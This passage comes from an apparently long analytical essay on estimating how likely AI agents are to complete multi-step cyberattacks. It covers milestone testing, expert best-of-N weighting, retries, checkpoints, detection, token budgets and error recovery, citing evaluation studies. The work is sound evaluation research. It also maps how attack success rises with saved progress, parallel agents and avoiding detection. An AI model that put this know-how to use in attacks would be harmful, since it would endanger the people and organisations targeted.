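| Fibonacci calculation | 3 | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates were good, averaging 44% compared with 46% for the full runs. Only the task of modifying a program had a success rate outside the interval. Under outcome grading, the full runs averaged 58%, and seven of the ten rates were above the 97.5% quantile.

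Some of the seven are narrow misses. A rate measured in 100 runs can easily be off by four or five percentage points, which is enough to explain the marathon and Collatz results. But chance can't plausibly explain the results for the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks, where the outcome rates exceed the milestone estimates by 18 to 40 points.

The estimates were too low because agents often reached the right answer without passing the team's milestones. In the freon task, 91 runs ended with the correct answer, but in 33 of those the agent failed at least one milestone. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone required kilometres per hour. In another task, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess a later answer from 12 options. Agents also sometimes did the work but did not submit it.

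Most attacks have no close equivalent to a lucky guess among 12 options, so the size of the error on these puzzles is a poor guide to its size in an attack. The direction of the error generalizes better, because if the measured rates are correct, their product is the probability of success by one route, and any other route adds to it. The 97.5% quantile is therefore an upper bound for that route only, but a safety evaluation needs a bound on success by any route. Each added milestone makes this worse by narrowing the route further. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most methods for grading an agent's intermediate steps still follow a single reference path and penalize valid alternatives.

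### Expert best-of-N

If the agent never passes some milestone, Phuong and colleagues turn to a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible continuations from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the step gets a weight of

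1/(i(i + 1))

The estimated probability of success is the product of these weights over all steps. The weight for number i is 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Over an endless list the weights add up to 1, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). By picking number i, the expert supplies log2(i(i + 1)) bits of information, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

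The weight cannot exceed one half, even at a step the agent nearly always passes. If an expert accepts the model's first suggestion at ten steps in a row, the estimate is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand, although the agent may have needed no help.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on the same ten tasks, with three attempts at each and 16 continuations at every step. All ten estimates were below the success rates in full runs and bore little relation to them. For the freon task, the estimate was 0.2%, compared with 91% under outcome grading. For repeated doubling, it was 0.4%, compared with 96%. The formula gives 0.4% if the expert accepts the first suggestion eight times. The estimates were low even though the team had left failed attempts out of the averages, which would tend to raise the estimates.

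Adding a trivial step to the end of a task, such as printing a line of text, halves the estimate but barely changes the true success rate. With enough of these steps, an easy task gets the same estimate as a very hard one, so no adjustment to the final number can give the right probability for both.

The underlying idea is sound. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, also draws samples from a process that makes success more common and then corrects for it. But the correct weight is the probability of a continuation under the agent alone, divided by its probability with the expert's help. For a step that almost any continuation would pass, this weight is close to 1. The team also tried multiplying the share of continuations that the expert judged useful at each step. The results for most tasks were much closer to the true rates, but the result for the freon task was still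 only 24%.

### Starting positions that are too good

A golden solution can also make the product too high, because it usually gives the agent a history of correct commands with no dead ends. An agent that reached the same milestone alone may have misread something or left a file in the wrong place along the way.

Suppose that step D in the chain A to E has a success rate of 0.7 from a clean position and 0.4 from a messy one, and that half of the agents that pass C are in a messy position. The correct factor for D is then 0.55, which gives an end-to-end probability of 0.178, compared with 0.227 if D is tested only from a clean position. Errors at several steps compound. If the true end-to-end probability were 0.227 and clean positions inflated the measured rates at B, C, D and E by 10% each, the product would be 0.332.

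The starting position made a large difference in the program-modifying task, where only seven attempts had passed the first milestone. The estimate for the task was 0.1% when attempts at the second milestone started from those seven, and 4.3% when they started from a golden solution. Only one of 100 full runs succeeded under strict grading, which is too little evidence to show which estimate was closer.

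Mistakes in an agent's history can lower its later success rate even if the next step is no harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had AI models keep a running total over many turns and edited the record of their earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this held for very large models as well as small ones. But the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did equally well whatever the record contained. This cause may therefore matter less for current agents, most of which reason in this way. Other causes, such as an alert that an earlier step set off, don't depend on how the agent reads its history.

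*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) tests starting positions more directly, using two versions of an AI model in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The weaker version had learned only from demonstrations, while the stronger had also been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Each version played until it was exactly two actions from finishing, and then both versions continued from identical copies of that position. The weaker version finished from 43.8% of the positions it had reached itself and from 58.6% of those the stronger version had reached. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 31.6% and 53.1%. These differences are uncertain because the weaker version reached only 16 positions in the first set and 19 in the second. They may also be partly due to the two versions getting that far in different tasks.

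Starting an agent from positions it has reached itself avoids the problem, but restoring them exactly can be difficult. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the intermediate states of programming agents by repeating every recorded command in a fresh copy of the environment and checking that the output matched. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. In the others, the output contained values that changed between executions. An attack on a network with active users and defenders would probably be harder to replay.

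Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for restarting the agent. Shen and colleagues asked AI judges to mark the first mistake in failed runs, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after the marked step. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 steps they measured. An evaluator who guesses from an agent's untidy history how much it will reduce the chance of success may be similarly wrong.

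### Failing a step and never reaching it

An agent that doesn't complete a step may have tried and failed, or it may never have reached the step. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes long security tasks designed to distinguish the two. In the main task, the agent has to find a randomly generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value to get the final result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, found the value in only six of 15 runs and succeeded in five of those six. Nine of its ten failures therefore happened because it hadn't found the value, not because it couldn't remember or reuse it.

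Counting runs that never reached a step as failures at that step counts the earlier failure twice. The correct calculation multiplies 6/15 for finding the value by 5/6 for the rest, which gives 0.33. If an evaluator recorded the nine runs that never found the value as failures to reuse it, the success rate for reuse would be 5/15, and multiplying that by 6/15 would give 0.13.

In the transcripts, the model kept trying to log in to one service instead of exploring the others, which may explain why it so often missed the value. To test this, the team generated 92 new versions of the task with eight intermediate actions. The agent attempted each version three times: once with a message explaining which protocol each service used, once with an irrelevant message of the same length, and once with no message. Because of technical faults, the two messages could be compared in only 87 versions.

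| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, irrelevant message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the value, helpful message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task, irrelevant message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, helpful message | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task after finding the value (all runs) | 97.6% | 36.1% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the helpful message removed most of the failures, which is strong evidence that exploration was the obstacle. In a repeat of the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same message made the agent less likely to find the value. Without help, it nearly always found the value but usually failed later, for reasons the study doesn't establish.

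The result shows the risk of reusing step success rates from an earlier model. An evaluator who knew that the newer model finds the value 98.9% of the time, and assumed that it completes the rest as reliably as the older one, would predict a success rate of 97%, but the actual rate was 44%.

A model can also score well from a late prepared start yet very rarely complete the whole task. Liu and Qian's weaker model finished from 56.5% of all positions in the first set of tasks, but it reached such a position in only 13.3% of its own runs and completed 5.8% of the tasks.

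### Prepared-start scores as factors in a product

The right starting positions for a prepared-start score depend on the attacker. If a skilled person carries out the early steps and then hands over to an AI agent, it may be best to start the agent from a golden solution to those steps. For an agent working alone, the evaluator should use positions that the same agent has reached, with the history and remaining time and budget it would have had at that point.

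The targets used to test each step also have to match the ones agents are attacking when they reach that step in a full attack. If the agents that reach the later steps are mostly attacking weak targets, as in the earlier example, then testing those steps from prepared starts on every target makes the product of the success rates too low. This can happen even if every prepared start is a perfect copy of a real position.

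The score also has to be a pass rate. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on separate stages of a security assessment, giving them an expert's results from the previous stage. Several of its scores measure how closely a model's list of weaknesses matches the experts' list. Such a score can show where a model is weak, but multiplying it by the other scores doesn't give the probability that the whole attack succeeds. An attacker may need only one correct entry on the list, and a list that is mostly right may lack that entry.

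Choosing milestones carefully can reduce the number of routes that the product leaves out. "Controls the server" is a better milestone than "used this method to take control of the server" because it counts every way of taking control. It still excludes some successes if an agent can reach the goal without controlling the server.

Evaluators can check a prepared start by comparing the step's success rate from that start with its rate in full runs. In 100 full runs of the chain A to E, about 36 will reach step D. If D's success rate in those runs is close to its rate from the prepared start, the prepared start is probably a fair substitute. With so few runs, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be chance, but a gap of 20 would suggest that the prepared start doesn't represent the situations the agent reaches in full runs.

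## Retries, restarts and saved progress

How much retries help an attacker depends on whether a failure erases every step passed so far (a full reset) or only the failed attempt (saved progress).

If an attacker makes three independent attempts at the whole chain A to E, each with a 0.227 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.227)^3 = 0.54

With saved progress, the attacker can instead make up to three tries at each step. The chance of passing C rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5^3 = 0.875, and multiplying the five improved rates gives an overall success probability of 0.84. Both attackers make at most 15 step attempts (tries at a single step).

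The gap is wider if the attacker can restart or retry freely until all 15 step attempts are used. In the middle row of this table, passing C saves the attacker's progress. A failure before that point sends the attacker back to A, and a later failure sends them back to D.

| What a failure erases | Chance of success within 15 step attempts | Average step attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (full reset) | 0.67 | 14.3 |
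| Everything since the last checkpoint, with one checkpoint after C | 0.86 | 10.0 |
| Nothing (saved progress) | 0.999 | 6.9 |

The rule matters far more for a harder chain. An attacker with a 0.1 chance of success at each of five steps needs 50 step attempts on average with saved progress, but about 111,000 if every failure resets the chain to the first step.

Real attacks usually involve both saved progress and restarts. A stolen password may still work after a later step fails, but the attacker may have to start over if defenders notice the intrusion and rebuild the affected machines. Defenders can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed, without making any step harder, by changing passwords and rebuilding machines often enough to destroy saved progress.

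### Counting completion windows

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how these rules affect a campaign with a budget of B step attempts. Checkpoints divide their k-step chain into segments, and a failure sends the agent back to the start of its current segment. The whole chain is one segment under a full reset, and each step is its own segment when progress is saved.

If every step has the same small success rate p, the probability of completing the chain is approximately

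full reset: B · p^k

saved progress: (B · p)^k / k!

Under a full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row, which has probability p^k. The run can start at about B points, so the attack succeeds with probability about B · p^k. With saved progress, the k successes can come at any of the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose those attempts, so the probability is about (B · p)^k/k!. These approximations hold for large B and small p, as long as B · p^k is small under a full reset and B · p is small with saved progress.

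With p = 0.001, four steps and 100 step attempts, the results are:

| Rule | Approximation | Probability | Effect of doubling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | B · p^4 | 1 × 10^−10 | × 2 |
| One checkpoint halfway | (B · p^2)^2 / 2 | 5 × 10^−9 | × 4 |
| Saved progress | (B · p)^4 / 24 | 4 × 10^−6 | × 16 |

Success is about 40,000 times more likely with saved progress than with a full reset. Saved progress also makes the estimate much more sensitive to the assumed number of attempts. An evaluator who assumes half as many attempts as an attacker makes will understate the probability by a factor of two under a full reset and by a factor of 16 with saved progress.

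The paper also proves an upper bound that allows each step to have a different rate. In any successful campaign, the agent must at some point get through each segment without a failure. Call the attempts in which it does so a completion window. With a segments, the number of ways to place the windows within the budget is

(B − k + a) choose a

For any one placement, the probability that all the required attempts succeed is at most p1 · p2 · … · pk, so the probability of completing the chain is at most this product times the number of placements. Under a full reset there is only one window, which can end at any attempt from k to B, so the bound is (B − k + 1) · p1 · p2 · … · pk. With four steps and 100 attempts, there are 97 placements.

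Adding up the placements counts some campaigns more than once, so the bound is useful only when success is rare. For the chain A to E with 15 step attempts under a full reset, the bound is 11 × 0.227 = 2.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### What forty failures can certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to results from the 2024 study that introduced the milestone method. In that study, two early Gemini models each made ten attempts from the start of each milestone in a four-milestone task, and failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many step attempts an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%.

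Forty failures are consistent with success rates above zero, but at this confidence level they rule out any set of rates that would produce forty failures less than 2.5% of the time. Among the remaining sets, the product of the four rates is largest when each rate is about 0.088, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. That largest product is about 0.00006.

Under a full reset, the bound (B − 3) × 0.00006 stays below 1% for up to 169 step attempts. An exhaustive computer calculation of the exact risk extends this limit to 185. With saved progress, the same record supports a risk below 1% for only 10 step attempts. Ten attempts allow for four successful steps and six failures, and a persistent attacker would accept far more failures than that.

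More testing helps much less if attackers can save their progress:

| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Step attempts covered, full reset | Step attempts covered, saved progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests multiplies the attempt budget they cover by roughly 15 under a full reset, but only by about two with saved progress. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000 for a budget of a million step attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed runs under a full reset and 16 million with saved progress. Direct testing can't provide 16 million runs, so a safety case for a campaign with saved progress would need other support, such as a limit on the number of attempts.

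Checkpoints also affect which steps are worth testing. Suppose the first three of four steps form one segment and the last step is a segment of its own. With a large enough budget, the agent will almost certainly get through the last step, so that step's success rate hardly affects the risk. The best test plan then divides nearly all of the runs equally among the first three steps.

These guarantees require three assumptions:

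1. The agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and a failure erases everything the reset rule says it does.
2. Every attempt uses up part of the budget.
3. After every possible history, the chance of passing the next step is no higher than the rate in the tests.

The third assumption is the most demanding, and the tests don't check it. It fails if a hidden cause makes some campaigns much easier than others, or if an agent learns from its mistakes. Suppose that each of four steps has a success rate of 0.05 on the first try and 0.2 after a failure, because the error message helps the agent. Tests of first tries would measure only the 0.05 rate. With saved progress and three tries at each step, an evaluator who used that rate for every try would predict a 0.04% chance of completing the chain, but the true chance would be 2.4%.

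### Attempts that share a cause

If m attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^m. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models AI agents with methods from reliability engineering, lists independence as an assumption for interpreting repeated trials. If a shared cause affects the attempts, the formula usually overestimates the chance of at least one success.

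Suppose C has a success rate of 0.5 because it always works on half of all targets and never works on the rest. An attacker who fails once at C will fail every time on that target, so retrying C there doesn't help. With saved progress and three tries at each step, the end-to-end probability is 0.48 instead of 0.84. With three attempts at the whole chain, it is 0.42 instead of 0.54.

Differences between targets therefore raise the chance that an attack passes every step above the product of the average rates, but they make retries less useful than calculated. In the earlier five-step example, the success rate at every step is 0.9 on weak targets and 0.1 on strong ones, with equal numbers of each. For that example, the table shows the chance that at least one attempt at the whole chain succeeds against a single target.

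| Calculation | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and attempts both independent | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Correct rate for one attempt, then independent retries | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

An analyst who corrects only the first error goes from a large underestimate to a large overestimate.

Shared causes are easy to find in tests of AI agents. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, with eight attempts at every chain. The agents completed between 39% and 67% of the chains on an average attempt. If the attempts had been independent, every agent would have completed at least 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts, but the agents actually completed 60% to 84%. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed the same 16% of the chains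 and completed another 16%, so much of the difficulty lay in the chains themselves.

The same pattern appeared when models retried a single piece of work. Two of the models fixed 30% of their mistakes after being told once that their work had failed a check. If each further round had independently fixed 30% of the remaining mistakes, the models would have fixed 94% within eight rounds. They fixed only 54% to 59%, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points.

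A failed attempt may also make the next one worse. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent whose earlier mistakes remain in the text it reads before trying again. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p0 and each later one with a lower probability p1, the chance of success within m attempts is

p0 + (1 − p0) · [1 − (1 − p1)^(m − 1)]

Yang fits this model to an agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Independent retries would have given 98.6%. The model matches the data if p1 is 0.113, but this is weak evidence for it, since one adjustable number can always be made to fit one result. The same figures would result if the agent could never solve 19% of the problems and had a 94% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. Another agent in Yang's data started afresh each time, so old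 mistakes couldn't mislead it. It solved 33% of its problems in one attempt and 50% in five, while independent attempts would have given 87%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in difficulty between problems, which could explain much of the first agent's gap too.

*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for correlated attempts. If the success of any two attempts has correlation ρ, then m attempts are worth about

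m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. In the example with weak and strong targets, ρ is 0.42, so ten attempts are worth about 2.1. Independent retries at a rate of 0.30 would then give 0.52, close to the correct 0.50. However many attempts the attacker makes, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.4.

Evaluators can avoid the correction by calculating the chance of success for each target before averaging, as they would for several passes in a row. For at least one success in m runs, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses a standard estimator. If c of n runs on a target succeed, the estimate is

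1 − [(n − c) choose m] / [n choose m]

With one success in ten runs, this method gives a 0.5 probability of at least one success in five attempts. Putting the measured rate of 0.1 into the formula for independent attempts would give 0.41. Estimates made that way are too low on average because of random error in the measured rate.

### One target or many

An attacker who moves to a new target gets another chance of finding a weak one. If half of all targets never allow step C in the chain A to E, ten attempts at the whole chain on one target have a 0.50 probability of at least one success. One attempt on each of ten randomly chosen targets raises that probability to 0.92, the value given by the formula for independent attempts.

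The right figure depends on whose risk the analyst is estimating. A criminal who will accept any victim has a 0.92 chance of finding one. For a company worried about a determined attacker, the figure is 0.50 if it doesn't know whether it has the weakness, close to 1 if it knows it does, and close to 0 if it knows it doesn't.

Changing targets doesn't help when the cause of failure stays with the attacker, such as an AI model that can't carry out C. If there is a 50% chance that the model can carry out C on every target and a 50% chance that it never can, the chance of at least one success is only 0.50, even with an unlimited number of targets.

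The expected number of successes is simpler because it doesn't depend on whether the attempts are correlated. Correlation only changes how widely the total can vary. An analyst estimating average yearly harm from attacks on many targets can therefore use the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For repeated attempts on one target, the analyst needs the probability that the whole campaign succeeds, since breaking into the same company twice seldom does twice the damage.

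### Detection and lockout

Some systems lock an account after a few failures, which limits how many times an attacker can try. If the limit at C is three tries and the tries are independent, the chance of passing C can't exceed 0.875.

Detection limits attempts less predictably. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then end the campaign. Every attempt has one of three outcomes: success, a failure that ends the campaign, or a failure after which the attacker can try again with the same odds. The chance that the campaign ends in success is therefore

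s / (s + (1 − s) · d)

Under a full reset, s is the probability for the whole chain. With saved progress, the formula applies to each step separately, and multiplying the five results gives the end-to-end probability. For the chain A to E, with no other limit on the number of attempts, the results are:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Full reset | Saved progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
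| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Without detection, an attacker who keeps trying always succeeds eventually, whether a failure means restarting or resuming from saved progress. If every failure ends the campaign, saved progress doesn't help, and the probability of success is the product of the step success rates. Even a modest chance of detection after each failure greatly lowers the probability of success, because a campaign that relies on retries usually contains several failures.

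This calculation probably overstates the attacker's chance of success. Successful steps can also raise alerts, and defenders who share what they have found may stop the same attacker elsewhere. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

Tests on cyber ranges provide little information about d. AISI concluded from its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable targets. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI is building harder evaluations with active defences. If nobody in a test responds to an agent's mistakes, the agent can retry at no risk, as in the top row of the table. The result may then greatly overstate the agent's chances against a company that monitors its network.

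### Longer runs as retries

An agent can also retry within a single run. It tries a command, reads the error message and tries something else until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). A larger budget allows more retries, planning and checking. The agent keeps the access and information it has gained, so retrying within a long run is mostly like resuming from saved progress. Starting a new run in a fresh environment is closer to a full reset, although it also clears away earlier mistakes.

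Small token budgets can make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford.

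On long tasks, a tight token limit can hide a model's ability altogether. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. It also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that limit rises to 14 hours.

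One long run isn't equivalent to many short ones. As an illustration, AISI describes a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. The larger budget would also cover 25 runs of 2 million tokens each. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded. But if the 5% is an average over many tasks, and the model always solves one in twenty of them and never solves the rest, 25 short runs would solve no more tasks than one.

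The evidence suggests that many tasks are closer to the second case. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs varies relatively little between successful runs of the same task. A run that stops well short of that number will almost always fail, however often the evaluator repeats it. The average success rate over many tasks still rises smoothly with the token budget, because different tasks need different numbers of tokens.

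*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs splitting the same total budget. The ten runs together counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
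| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Restarts helped most on the last two benchmarks, where the model only has to give an answer and has no work in progress to lose. On the other three, where the agent builds up files and results, restarts added only three to six points. Attacks on computer networks resemble these three more closely, though the comparison didn't include any cyber tasks. Newer models tended to gain less from restarts, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

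Retries within a run are correlated too. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked without telling them whether any was correct, more than 90% of the runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. Feedback helped on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points to the success rate when the model learned whether each answer was right, and nine when it didn't. An attacker often gets such feedback automatically, for example when a system accepts or rejects a password.

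At some point, starting again becomes a better use of the budget than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Longer runs kept improving the results, but eventually each extra token improved them less than it would have in a new, independent session. In the tests by AISI and Irregular, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes first fell as the budget grew, then rose as more of the money went to runs that could no longer succeed.

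Attackers can also divide a budget among agents that work together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 agents twelve long tasks, including exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on ten of the twelve tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested that setup. An estimate based on independent attempts by single agents may therefore understate what the same budget can achieve.

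The token budget has to be consistent throughout an end-to-end estimate. A step success rate from a long run already includes the agent's own retries, so a formula for three tries should be applied to it only if the attacker starts three such runs. If an evaluator tests five steps with 50 million tokens each, multiplying the five success rates gives an estimate for an attacker who can use up to 250 million tokens. AISI gave each full run on its ranges 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

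## Recovery from errors and human help

An attacker can also recover from a failed step by repairing it, which means that somebody notices the error, works out its cause and corrects it. Simply trying again skips the diagnosis, so the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If p is the chance of passing a step without any correction, and v is the share of errors that somebody catches and fixes, the effective success rate is

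p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − v)

A step fails only if an error occurs (probability 1 − p) and nobody fixes it (probability 1 − v). With v = 0.5, the success rates in the chain A to E become 0.95, 0.9, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the end-to-end probability rises from 0.23 to 0.52.

This calculation uses the same v for every step, but errors at the hardest step may also be the hardest to fix. If v is 0.2 at C and 0.5 elsewhere, the end-to-end probability is 0.41. If p comes from a long run, which already includes the agent's own corrections, v should count only the repairs someone else would make.

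### Noticing and fixing

The share v is the product of the share of errors that somebody notices and the share of noticed errors that they then fix. For the chain A to E, some combinations give these results:

| Errors noticed | Noticed errors fixed | v | End-to-end probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.70 |

If half of all errors are silent, meaning nothing reveals them, v can't exceed 0.5 however skilled the attacker is at fixing errors. Silent errors also make retries less useful, because an attacker who doesn't know a step failed has no reason to repeat it. If half of the failures at C are silent and the attacker never returns to them, three independent tries give a success rate of 0.66 instead of 0.875, and unlimited tries give only 0.67.

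AI agents make many errors of this kind. Mittal uses the term "confident-wrong" for a fluent, well-formed answer that is incorrect and shows no sign of doubt. No one will notice the error unless they check the answer or its consequences.

### How often agents repair their own mistakes

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) estimate v almost directly. For each of 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of AI agents, they checked whether the agent later fixed it without help. Agents fixed 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps.

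On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of them, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. With the lowest and highest of these rates, the chain A to E has end-to-end probabilities of 0.47 and 0.63. A newer model can therefore be considerably more dangerous than an older one even if it makes just as many errors at first. All three models are now well behind the best available, so current agents may repair a larger share of their errors.

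Repairing only some of the errors didn't help much. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error, compared with 18.0% where they repaired some and 20.6% where they repaired none. We would expect roughly this pattern if most steps are necessary, because one remaining error is then enough to make the run fail.

Small models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, later recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps.

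*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 longer runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. The recovery rate is lower than in Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks partly because it counts whole runs rather than single errors. An agent with a 55% chance of repairing each error would repair both errors in a two-error run only about 30% of the time.

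Whether agents recovered depended heavily on the feedback they received. In software engineering, agents failed to notice their first mistake through reasoning alone in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. An agent can therefore fail to notice a mistake, or notice it and fail to fix it, so an evaluator can't assume that a value of v from programming tasks applies to an attack. Some attack steps, such as logging in, give immediate feedback, but others may seem to have worked when they haven't, such as copying data that turns out to be incomplete.

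In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so it gave no sign that the run had failed.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

Agents' mistakes tend to cluster. In the software tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

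Hard tasks and weak models also produce clusters of errors, so these figures don't show how often one mistake causes the next. Suppose that each step has a 50% chance of error in 7% of runs and a 1% chance in the rest, and that errors don't affect later steps. A step would then be wrong about 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, almost exactly as in the software tasks.

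Other evidence suggests that mistakes do cause further mistakes. An AI judge that read the runs classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new rather than consequences of earlier ones, but only 39% in the last third. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 runs, also found that early planning errors carried over into later actions.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues provides stronger evidence. When they added errors to the record of earlier answers, models without a reasoning stage became less accurate at the same task. They attribute this to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

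Asking the models to check their earlier answers at every turn didn't solve the problem. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models, which had no such problem, gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. Deleting old turns from the record worked better, but this is only possible when the agent no longer needs them.

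Errors that follow an earlier error affect the end-to-end probability only if the earlier one can be repaired, since otherwise it ends the attack. Suppose v is 0.5 and the first repaired error lowers the chance of passing each later step without correction by 20 percentage points, perhaps because it leaves a confusing record or a damaged file. The chain A to E then succeeds with probability 0.45 instead of 0.52.

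A repair may also make later repairs easier. After repairing one error, the agents in Duan and colleagues' study repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have reused what they had learned. The gap could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others, so an agent that has fixed one error of an easy type will probably fix the next one too.

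### Recovery credit in human reliability analysis

Nuclear risk analysts have long had to estimate v for human operators. They multiply the probability of an error by the probability that nobody corrects it in time, which corresponds to (1 − p)(1 − v) in the repair formula. Allowing for correction in this way, known as "recovery credit", can change the result enormously. In *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis*, Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter (2016) report that analysts' estimates for similar actions could differ by orders of magnitude. They set out stricter rules for a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation.

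In that method, the credit depends on what caused the error and who is checking. The numbers in this table are the probability that the check fails to correct the error:

| Cause of the error | Operator's own review | Extra crew member | Next shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step in most procedures | Depends on time | 0.5 | Depends on time |
| Lapse of attention | Depends on time | No credit | Depends on time |
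| Misreading or miscommunicating data | No credit | No credit | Depends on time |
| Misinterpreting an instruction | No credit | 0.5 | Depends on time |

Operators get no credit for catching their own misinterpretation of an instruction because they would probably read it the same way again. Even for a skipped step, the newer rules allow credit for self-review only if a second cue, such as an alarm, prompts the operator to look again while there is still enough time to act.

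Where credit for recovery depends on the time available, the method uses THERP's dependence levels. For example, if a fully independent check would miss 1% of errors, the method sets the miss rate at about 51% when less than 15 minutes are available. It treats the check as independent only when more than an hour is available.

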